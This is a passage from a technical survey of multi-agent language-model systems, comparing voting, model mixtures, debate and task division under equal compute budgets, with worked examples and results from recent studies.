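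To explain the benefit of diversity, Yang and colleagues propose an effective number of channels, calculated from the similarity of the agents' written answers. It equals 1 if all the answers are alike and N if N answers have nothing in common. On ARC, a set of school science questions, giving the agents personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved the accuracy of their votes by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised it only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas changed the wording of the answers more than they changed which questions the agents got wrong.

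### Mixtures that beat copies

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports the strongest result for mixing models. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each gave one answer to each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Their vote got 70.0% right, while a vote over 32 answers from Qwen3-235B got 43.3%. A mixture also won by 12.5 to 16.7 points when Liu matched group size and members' accuracy, so the gain did not come only from adding stronger models.

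The size of the gain may not carry over to other conditions, because Liu's models scored far below their usual level. The four-model vote got 46% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 85%. Liu may have run or scored the models in a way that caused many avoidable errors, which a mixture easily removes if they differ between models. Liu also acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

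Chen compared copies with a mixture at roughly equal strength, using six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between copies of the best one. With three answers on each side, the mixture scored 2.7 points higher on average. It scored higher in all 60 splits of the data, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting but not established.

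When Chen did not match the models for strength, a group's vote usually scored below its best member. Across the 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, the vote averaged 2 points below the best member on an easier mix of questions and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro. In a 2026 test on Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. The five-model vote by Fortuna and Bertalanič also scored below its strongest member.

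### Errors that different models share

Different models often fail on the same questions, which limits how much mixing them helps. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) studied more than 350 models. According to Chen's summary, they found that the models' errors were substantially correlated, especially for pairs that were more accurate or came from the same company. A mixture of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than one would expect from the number of developers behind it.

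In Liu's tests, the error correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different families. Using different families therefore removed less than a third of the correlation. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, all four models gave the same wrong answer 3% of the time, and when all four agreed, they were right only 77% of the time. In some of these shared errors, they had all followed the same textbook convention, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit when the question required another.

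Chen shows that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how well a larger group can do. A system that selects one of its members' answers fails whenever all of them are wrong. If that happens on a share β of questions, no vote or other selection method can score above 1 − β. This limit, the co-failure ceiling, is the equivalent of coverage for a mixed group. It does not apply to an aggregator that can write a new answer.

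For example, suppose that two pools of three models each face four types of two-option question, all equally common:

| Question type | Models that fail in pool A | Models that fail in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1 |
| Second | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Ceiling | 100% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 25% | 75% |

In both pools, every model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, so their errors are uncorrelated. Yet the pools' ceilings differ by 25 points and their votes by 50. Pool A has the higher ceiling but a much worse vote, because usually only one of its models is correct. It would do very well with a verifier that could pick out the correct answer, but voting is a poor substitute.

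Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers to measure the ceiling, the share of problems that at least one model gets right. On 330 problems from MATH-500, the best model scored 83.6%, and the ceiling was 94.8%. All 67 models failed on the remaining 5.2%, more than twice the 2.1% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On 63 hard programming problems, the best of 18 models scored 82.5%, and the ceiling was 92.1%.

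Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, and every question was answered correctly by at least one model. But with so many models, some will pick the right option by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. The share of multiple-choice questions that at least one model gets right can therefore greatly overstate what a mixture could achieve on open-ended questions.

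Reaching the ceiling requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four ways of predicting the right model from the question's text, using 15 models on the easier mix. Perfect predictions would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. The most successful predictor gained about half a point, and two others did worse than always using the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a description of every model's strengths and sent every question to the best single model.

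### When a weaker model is worth adding

Whether a weaker model is a better addition than another copy depends on how the group chooses its answer. Take the earlier invented test, where each copy of a strong model has a 0.9 chance on 60 two-option questions and a 0.2 chance on the other 40, for an average of 62%. Two copies have already answered, and the designer can add a third copy or one of three weaker models. All three weaker models average 50%, and their errors on any one question are independent of the copies' errors:

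| Third member | Chance on the 60 | Chance on the 40 | Vote of three is right | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| Weaker, with the same strengths | 0.8 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Weaker, equally good at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Weaker, with opposite strengths | 0.4 | 0.65 | 62.8% | 90.7% |

With a reliable verifier, a new model can raise the score only by solving questions that both copies fail. There are about 26 of these, nearly all among the hard 40. The new model is worth adding if it solves more of them than another copy would at the same cost. Its overall accuracy doesn't matter, because the verifier discards its wrong answers. The two models that are weaker overall but better on the hard questions add 13 and 17 points, compared with 6 for a third copy.

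In a vote, the third member matters only when the two copies disagree. If copies are right with probability p_k on question k, they disagree with probability 2p_k(1 − p_k). Here that means about 11 of the easy questions and 13 of the hard ones. A third copy would settle 52% of these disagreements correctly, so a new model must do better than 52% on the same questions, even though the strong model's overall accuracy is 62%. In symbols, if the new model is right with probability q_k, it beats a third copy when

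Σ p_k(1 − p_k)(q_k − p_k) > 0, summed over all questions

The same is true for any even number of existing voters. A different model is a better addition than another copy only if it is right more often on the questions where the existing voters are tied. It cannot correct the 26 questions that both copies get wrong, however good it is. One different model is enough to help a group with a verifier, but a vote can overcome the copies' shared errors only if it includes enough different models to outvote the copies.

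A designer can apply both rules by testing the candidates on a sample of questions with known answers, which also addresses Mayo-Wilson's worry about unknown landscapes. The sample should resemble the real task in format as well as subject, and each mixture should be compared with as many extra copies of the best model as the same money would buy. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MMLU, although their system used an aggregator to merge answers instead of counting votes. Adding answers from the equally strong Llama-3.1-8B to thirty answers from Qwen2-7B raised accuracy by about 2%. Adding answers from a coding model that scored 5% lower than Qwen reduced accuracy by more than 1.5%.

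## What discussion between copies adds at equal compute

Copies in a debate see one another's work, unlike copies that only vote or submit attempts to a checker. Each copy first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. After one or more rounds of revision, the group usually takes a vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this with copies of ChatGPT in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. One of their problems was to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

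In the first round, one copy set up a wrong equation, tried a few values and settled on 40 rubies and 225 gems. The other correctly worked out 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595 gems. After they read each other's solutions, the first copy accepted the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560, while the other kept 595. After another exchange, both answered 595.

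With three copies and two rounds, debate solved 85% of school arithmetic problems, compared with 81% for a vote and 77% for a single copy. On sums with six two-digit numbers, debate scored 82%, a vote 69% and a single copy 67%. The margins of error were between 2 and 5 points. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer but the group ended with the right one, which a vote cannot do.

However, the debate had a larger budget. By the token formula given earlier, three copies debating for two rounds use as many tokens as nine separate answers if prompts are as long as answers. The vote counted only three answers. Huang and colleagues (2024) later gave voting and debate the same number of answers on GSM8K, again with three copies debating for two rounds. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that debate did no better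 than the vote.

### When revision helps and when it hurts

A round of discussion can correct copies that were wrong and mislead copies that were right. Let a be the chance that a wrong copy becomes right in one round, and b the chance that a right copy becomes wrong. If a share p of the copies is right, the round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that this is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. In a group that is 80% right, one round of discussion corrects a fifth of the wrong 20% and misleads a tenth of the right 80%. The group gains 4 points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 76%. A group that is 50% right gains 10 points and loses 5, so its accuracy rises to 55%. A second round takes the stronger group down to 73.2% and the weaker one up to 58.5%, and with more rounds both approach 66.7%.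 Wrong copies are twice as likely as right ones to change their minds in this example, but discussion still harms the stronger group because it starts with four times as many right copies as wrong ones.

A verifier can raise the threshold. If it accepts every correct revision but only a tenth of the harmful ones, b falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 95%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, counted such changes in debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU-Hard exam questions, 4.5% of all copies went from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong. About 56% of answers were right at the start, so a was roughly 0.10 and b roughly 0.045, which puts the threshold near 69%. At these rates, debate should help this model a little on these questions and hurt one that starts at 80%.

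The simple model treats a and b as constants, but in these debates they depended on the other copies' answers. When most of its peers were right, a wrong copy adopted their answer 89% of the time on MMLU-Hard and 79% on the arithmetic problems of GSM-Hard. When most of its peers were wrong, a right copy changed its answer 60% of the time on MMLU-Hard but only 24% on GSM-Hard. Correct answers were more persuasive than wrong ones, especially in arithmetic, where a copy can check the working. But when right copies usually yield to a wrong majority, as they did on MMLU-Hard, discussion does much the same as a vote because it spreads the answer that was already the most common.

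### Why identical copies have nothing to tell each other

If all the copies have the same prompt, each message depends only on the question, the shared weights and the sender's random draws. The draws have nothing to do with which answer is right, so a perfect reasoner who had the question and the weights could learn nothing about the answer from the messages. This is why exchanging messages adds no information unless some copy has evidence the others lack, as *PACE* proves in the theorem mentioned earlier.

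Real models reason imperfectly, and following a derivation is often easier than finding one, so a copy can benefit from seeing another's reasoning even when it contains no new facts. Someone multiplying two large numbers in their head would benefit from seeing the working on paper, even though the product follows from the numbers themselves. Similarly, the correct solution to the treasure problem contained no facts beyond those in the question, but it showed the other copy a calculation it had failed to make.

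A copy that reads another copy's output gains computation that the other copy has already done. The theorem does not show whether this is the best use of a given number of tokens, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats that as a question for experiments.

### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate leaves each copy's expected accuracy unchanged. In their model, a copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the copy gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After every round, the copy adds one to an answer's count for each copy that gave that answer, including itself.

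Suppose five copies each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, three of the five answer correctly. If each copy adds those five answers to its counts, they become 6 and 4, and the probability is still 60%. If four happen to answer correctly, the probability rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out on average, so the expected probability stays at 60% however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call this a martingale.

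A vote among the five initial answers is right 68.3% of the time, helped by the copies having answered independently. After one round of discussion, a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time because all five copies have shifted in the same direction.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that a copy counts its peers' answers and ignores their reasons. Supporters of debate hope that correct arguments persuade more often than mistaken ones, and the rates that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured suggest that they do. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. The accuracy of the final vote was less steady, and for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of formal logic questions, it fell from 56% after two rounds of debate to 48% after five. The theoretical model is best understood as a neutral case, and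 real debates can do better or worse than it predicts.

The experiments used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven question sets. These are the averages:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One run | 67.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 74.7% |
| Debate, two rounds | 71.5% |
| Debate, three rounds | 69.5% |
| Debate, five rounds | 69.1% |

Two rounds of debate scored 4.5 points higher than one run, but 3.1 points lower than a vote on the copies' initial answers. The discussion therefore used extra tokens and made the group's answer less accurate.

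Almost all of voting's average lead came from the two sets of arithmetic problems, where it beat two rounds of debate by about 11 points. Qwen got 99% of one set right by voting and 76% by debating. On the other five sets, debate and voting scored within a tenth of a point of each other. Voting does especially well in arithmetic because wrong answers scatter over many numbers, and discussion can lead copies to agree on one of those wrong numbers before the final vote.

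Choi and colleagues also tried to improve debate. When each copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's accuracy after two rounds rose from 73% to 76%, just below the 76.9% of a plain vote. In another version, they froze every answer as soon as it was right, which raised accuracy to 83% after five rounds. That version requires a verifier or someone who already knows the right answer, but the result shows that copies often reach the right answer during a debate and later abandon it.

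### Thirty copies and a placebo

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how much variety is left in a group after discussion. Their unit is an effective number of answers. It is 1 if all copies agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and N if all N answers differ. It measures variety, including variety among wrong answers, so it is not the same as the effective number of votes, which depends on error correlation. They found that it closely follows

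N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ = c × N^(−β)

Here ρ describes how similar the copies' answers are, and experimenters estimate c and β from the data. If β is zero, similarity does not change with group size, and the effective number can never exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the group. The law is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose measurements, published in 1913, showed that people each pull a rope less hard together than alone. The cause is different here, since the copies become redundant without making less effort.

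Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to groups of two, three and five copies and used it to predict results for groups of seven to thirty. The predictions were off by 5.5% on average for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 12% for Llama-3.1-8B. A small trial can therefore show whether a larger group is likely to contribute new answers.

To find out what causes the loss of variety, they compared three kinds of revision. In debate, each copy read the others' answers. In self-correction, it read only its own previous answer. In a placebo version, it read other copies' answers to unrelated questions, with the same length and format as in debate. The results for thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds of revision were:

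| Question set | What copies read | Effective number of answers | All thirty agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Peers' answers | 1.12 | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Own answer | 1.21 | 24% |
| MMLU-Hard | Irrelevant text | 1.37 | 14% |
| GSM-Hard | Peers' answers | 1.79 | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Own answer | 6.10 | 3% |
| GSM-Hard | Irrelevant text | 6.44 | 2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Peers' answers | 1.15 | 48% |
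| GPQA Diamond | Own answer | 1.29 | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Irrelevant text | 1.76 | 11% |

On MMLU-Hard, thirty debating copies had scarcely more variety than one copy, mainly because they already agreed almost completely before discussion began. Their similarity at that point was 0.97, where 1 means they always agree. On GSM-Hard, similarity started at 0.51 and debate raised it to 0.78. The placebo barely differed from self-correction on GSM-Hard, so the loss of variety must come from reading relevant answers rather than from having a longer prompt.

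Consensus after a debate is also weak evidence that the answer is right. All thirty copies agreed on an answer to 76% of the GPQA questions. They agreed on a wrong answer to 48% of all the questions, so a unanimous answer was wrong about 63% of the time.

Debate did not improve accuracy over self-correction, though it used roughly 9 to 13 times as many prompt tokens because each copy had to read 29 others' responses. On GSM-Hard, a single copy got 10% right, a vote after self-correction 28.2% and a vote after debate 26.4%. On the other two sets, the two methods were within a point of each other. The large gain on GSM-Hard therefore came from revising an answer, with or without peers. Some of it may be the benefit of reasoning before answering. The prompt required the answer before the reasoning, so a copy's own reasoning could influence its answer only from the second round on.

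Limiting how many peers each copy reads does not avoid the problem if the debate lasts longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna derive that, once copies mostly agree, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a factor of

(1 − α)^(kτ)

where k is the number of peers each copy reads per round, τ is the number of rounds, and α is the chance of adopting the majority's answer after reading one copy that holds it. Only the product kτ matters, so reading four peers for three rounds should have about the same effect as reading two for six. In their tests, such pairs ended with similar levels of agreement, except when the debate had only one round or the copies started far apart.

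Better models converged even more. Five copies of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, each right 87% of the time on MMLU-Hard, ended debate with an effective number of answers of 1.02. On GSM-Hard, the number was 1.24 for thirty copies of Qwen2.5-32B and 1.79 for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Mixing three model families raised the number on every question set, but only to between 1.27 and 2.25.

### Teams that talk their expert down

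Discussion can fail to make use of a member who knows more than the others. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises that psychologists designed for human teams. In one, a team of four imagines it has crash-landed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by their importance for survival. One member received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' final rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own. When the teams were told who the expert was, their error was still 82% higher than the expert's. Earlier studies found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is.

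In one transcript, the expert explained that a heating unit was unimportant because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another member praised this argument, then proposed a compromise that moved the unit up the ranking anyway. The more often a team compromised in this way, the further it fell behind its expert. Teams of eight did worse than teams of four or two. Compromising also protected teams from a saboteur, because it diluted the saboteur's bad ranking.

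Some of these teams were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or of GPT-4o-mini, and others combined the two models. The pattern was similar in all of them. Both models are old. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable causes the compromises, but they did not test this.

They also gave five sets of 100 benchmark questions to teams of different and often stronger models. Their headline result is that these teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but "best member" means whichever member did best on each question. To match that score, a team would have to pick the best member's answer every time, which no team can expect to do. Compared with the single model that was best overall, the teams were only half a point to 2 points behind on four sets and 10.5 points behind on the fifth, MATH-500.

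Teams that knew which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five sets, though in practice nobody has that information. Without it, discussion still scored 2 to 14 points higher than a plain vote. Differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance with so few questions, and the discussions used far more tokens. But discussion did better here than debate did among identical copies, which fits the idea that discussion helps only when members know different things.

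### Studies that equalise the budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covers nine studies that compare communicating groups with other uses of the same model. In studies that tested groups against both one quick pass and a vote or similar combination of independent answers, 123 results showed a group beating the single pass. In 53 of these, the group did not beat the combined answers. Most of those 53 wins over the single pass were small enough to be due to chance. Across all comparisons with combined answers or a budget-matched baseline, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average.

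In eight of the nine studies, the groups did worse on average. This does not show how often communication fails in general, because six of the nine were sceptical audits and the studies were not chosen at random.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test that matched total tokens, using 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote of sixteen answers scored 58.1%, using about 14,000. The difference could be chance, but debate is unlikely to have an advantage of more than 3.5 points. When the copies read answers to other questions instead of their peers' answers, they scored 55.0%, so the content of the discussion added at most a point or two. Mixture-of-agents, where one copy merges several answers, scored 7.2 points below voting at the same compute.

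Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used a different baseline, a single instance that uses the whole budget for one long chain of thought. The questions required combining several facts, and the models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Five kinds of group divided the same number of thinking tokens among their members, not counting prompts and final answers. The single instance was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 thinking tokens. At that budget no system could reason usefully, and debate averaged 37% against 29% for the single instance. At 500 tokens, debate averaged 38% and the single instance 39%.

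Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that a message can contain only part of what its sender knew, so an instance that keeps all its reasoning in one context avoids this loss. They add that this advantage can disappear when the context is so long or cluttered that the model overlooks relevant parts of it, because well-organised messages may then preserve more information than the single instance would use.

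The paper's title overstates its results. In the audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the groups averaged only 0.7 points below the single instance. Without the groups that worked through a question step by step in sequence, the rest averaged 0.2 points above it. Budgets were also hard to enforce on Gemini. A single instance wrote much less visible reasoning than its limit allowed, while groups wrote more in total because they made several calls. This may have helped debate score 66% on one question set with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 500-token budget, compared with 60% for the single instance.

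Wunderlich and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to discussion. They tested copies of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and limited every method to about 20 times the estimated computing time of one answer. A single answer was correct 64.3% of the time. The best voting setup scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%, so the two methods that let copies communicate beat voting by 1.3 and 2.7 points. When one instance criticised and revised its own answer, it scored lower than a single unrevised answer.

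| Test | Held equal | Opponent | Result for the communicating group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Number of copies | Vote of five | 3.1 points lower |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | Vote of sixteen or fewer | Debate 1.5 lower, mixture-of-agents 7.2 lower |
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | One long chain of thought | About level |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Limit on estimated computing time | Best vote within the limit | Debate 1.3 higher, mixture-of-agents 2.7 higher |

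The studies disagree partly because they compare groups with different baselines. Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning mode, so they did not compare a group with a single instance that thinks for longer. Their finding that groups beat voting is compatible with Tran and Kiela's finding that groups do not beat one long chain of reasoning.

The comparison also depends on how compute is measured. A model can process the text it reads all at once but must write its answer one token at a time, so reading a peer's message takes much less time than writing one. A count of total tokens gives reading the same weight as writing, while an estimate of computing time gives it much less. But the choice of measure cannot explain why communication beat voting, because voting reached its best score with about ten answers and did not improve with more.

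Model size is a more likely reason. Both tests on MMLU-Pro used Llama 3.1, but mixture-of-agents did much worse than voting with the 8-billion-parameter model and better with the 70-billion-parameter model. The method depends on a copy recognising the best reasoning among conflicting answers, which small models do poorly. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also arranged their copies differently.

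Chance may account for the rest. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, though comparisons between methods on the same questions are somewhat more precise. Wunderlich and colleagues also report only the best of several settings for each method. Debate and mixture-of-agents have more chances of a lucky high score because both the group size and the number of rounds or layers can be adjusted, while a vote has only the group size. Debate's 1.3-point lead could easily be chance. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is stronger evidence of a real difference, but it still needs to be replicated.

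When all the copies have the same evidence, discussion has shown no reliable advantage over a vote or a longer chain of thought using the same amount of compute. Communication looks most promising when a capable model writes a new answer after reading several others. More rounds of debate rarely help, and Wunderlich and colleagues always got their best debate scores with two rounds.

### One stronger agent or many weaker ones

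A fixed compute budget can run one agent for a long time or many agents briefly. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out which is better for yes-or-no questions. They measure an agent by its edge over guessing and assume that a single agent's edge grows in proportion to its budget raised to a power β. If β is 0.5, four times the budget doubles the edge. The group is arranged as a tree, where small teams vote and pass their verdicts up to further teams. Its edge grows with the number of agents raised to a power s. Splitting a budget among N agents divides each agent's edge by N^β, and combining their votes multiplies it by N^s. The group therefore does better exactly when s is greater than β.

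For a team of three, s depends on how correlated the members' errors are. If each member is right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 51.5% of the time, so the edge over chance grows by half. Liu and colleagues model correlated errors by assuming that members are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. At ρ = 0.78, the average correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for copies of small models, the team gains nothing 78% of the time, and its edge grows by 11%. The team uses three times as much compute as one agent, so a single agent is the better choice if tripling its compute would raise its edge by more than 11%. The team's 11% gain corresponds to an s of about 0.1, compared with 0.37 for independent agents.

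Errors in communication can cancel even that gain. If one verdict in twenty reaches the next level reversed, the edge shrinks by 10%. The 11% gain from voting doesn't quite make up for this loss, so the edge shrinks with every level, and a tall enough tree does no better than guessing. With slightly more reliable messages, the edge grows with each level instead. This abrupt change is the phase transition in the paper's title.

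According to the theory, a tree is useful when there are too many messages for one agent to read at once. An agent with room for 100,000 tokens, for example, can read at most 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. If all the messages fit, one agent should read them directly, since every intermediate level can lose information.

Longer thinking usually helps a great deal at first and then less and less, so β falls as the budget grows. Once longer thinking has nearly stopped helping, additional money may be better spent on a group of copies, even if they are strongly correlated. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions, and one of those assumptions is doubtful for copies of a model. A single correlation doesn't capture which questions the copies find hard, so it can leave out most of the gain from voting, as the effective number of votes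 can.

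## Dividing one task among copies

Copies can also each take a different part of one task. Each copy has its own context, so ten copies with 200,000-token contexts can work with two million tokens between them. They can search different sources or read different files, then share what they find. They can work at the same time, so the task finishes sooner. When copies repeat the whole task instead, each attempt covers no more material and takes just as long.

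The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the steps that must happen in sequence limit the saving in time. If these steps make up a share s of the work and N copies split the rest evenly, then

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a task takes one copy 100 minutes, including 20 minutes on steps that can't be divided, such as planning at the start and assembling the parts at the end. Sixteen copies need 5 minutes each for the other 80, so the task takes 25 minutes and is done 4 times as fast. However many copies work on it, the speed-up never exceeds 5. The sixteen copies still do 100 minutes of work in total, so dividing the task doesn't reduce the computation.

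Suppose a task takes one copy 100 minutes, and 20 of those minutes are work that can't be divided. Amdahl's law predicts that sixteen copies would finish in 25 minutes, but it assumes that dividing the work takes no time. If each extra copy adds one minute of briefing and merging, sixteen copies take 40 minutes. Nine copies are then the fastest, at about 37 minutes, and eighty copies take 100 minutes, the same as one copy.

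Briefing the copies takes effort because each one needs to know its own part and any decisions made elsewhere that affect it. A copy that receives only a summary of earlier work may lack a detail it needs. Two copies may unknowingly do the same job, or change the same file in incompatible ways, so that someone has to reconcile the versions. An early mistake, such as a wrong exchange rate, can carry over into everything later copies build on it. A single instance avoids most of these problems by keeping all its work in one context.

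### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the broadest test of these trade-offs. It compared 260 configurations, each combining a model, a task and one of five structures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the main experiments every agent in a group ran on the same model. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, later revised), gives a longer account.

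One structure was a single agent. In centralised groups, one agent handed out subtasks and checked the results, while in decentralised groups the agents discussed the work with each other. Hybrid groups did both. In independent groups, the agents never communicated, and a last step joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. These are the changes in average score relative to a single agent:

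| Task | Best group structure | Worst group structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, centralised groups raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study a company's revenue while another studied its costs and a third compared it with competitors. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted an object. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the object. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents added messages but saved no time.

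Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same average number of reasoning tokens, but the total number of tokens used still differed. Averaged over tasks, centralised groups succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Part of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from using more tokens.

In the same study, groups rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A group has less room to improve on an agent that already does well, but coordination still adds overhead. On software repair and terminal commands, this rule correctly predicted whether groups would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But groups mostly did worse on these two tasks, so always predicting that the single agent would do better might have been nearly as accurate.

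The threshold is also hard to separate from the kind of task. Financial analysis was difficult for a single agent and easy to divide, while Minecraft planning was easier for a single agent and hard to divide. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, but decentralised groups still raised the score to 66.4%. On web research, a single agent scored only 31.8%, but centralised groups scored almost no higher.

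The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results shows how uncertain the figure of 45% is. In the revised version, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when b is about 0.17, slightly above average. But the margin of error around 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other number were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

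### Claims that weakened between versions

The first version of the preprint had 180 configurations and four of the six tasks. The Google Research post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) presented its main results, including the claim that independent groups "amplified errors by 17.2x". Kim and Liu described this figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

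The revised preprint redefines the 17.2 as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The error rate in completed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent groups failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Failures could not have risen seventeenfold, because even a group that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent.

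The formula also predicts scores less accurately than it first did. On results held back from the fitting, the share of the variation in scores that it explains (R²) fell from 0.513 to 0.373. With a different measure of model ability, it is 0.413. Some of the fall may reflect the greater variety of tasks. However, three effects that were statistically significant in the first version disappeared in the second: accelerating returns to model ability and, on tasks with more tools, larger penalties for extra messages and for errors. A fourth effect, the loss of efficiency when tasks require many tools, shrank from −0.330 to −0.096.

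The 260 results come from only six tasks, so they are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, a single agent's score still reliably predicted how well any system did on the task. This does not show that extra agents are useless when a single agent already scores high. The term that describes this saturation did not pass the same test, and they call it a directional pattern.

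The formula still picks the best structure for 87% of configurations held back from the fitting. These configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest, although Kim and Liu described them as unseen tasks, and the formula predicts scores poorly on a benchmark it has not been fitted to. The published article calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The gains in financial analysis and losses in planning, which did not change between versions, are the most useful results for someone deciding whether to divide a task.

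### Handovers between workers

When work must happen in sequence, one copy can still finish a stage and pass a short note to the next. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the effect of such a note as

Gain = H(M | m) − βΔ

M is everything in the first worker's context, and m is the note it passes to the next worker. H(M | m) measures how much of the context the note leaves out. Leaving out clutter helps the next worker, but the note may also omit material that worker needs. Δ measures how much needed material is missing, and β sets how heavily that loss counts. Yu and colleagues argue that β is larger for stronger models, because those models can find what they need in a cluttered context and gain little from a summary. If the note contained the full context, the workers could reproduce whatever a single agent would do, so any gain or loss must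 come from shortening the context.

They tested this with teams of workers and single agents that followed the same plan, with the same limit on steps. The single agent kept its full context throughout. These are the teams' gains in percentage points, from the weakest model to the strongest:

| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | An object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
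| Collecting facts online | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | A few local details | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Prices, product details and search history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
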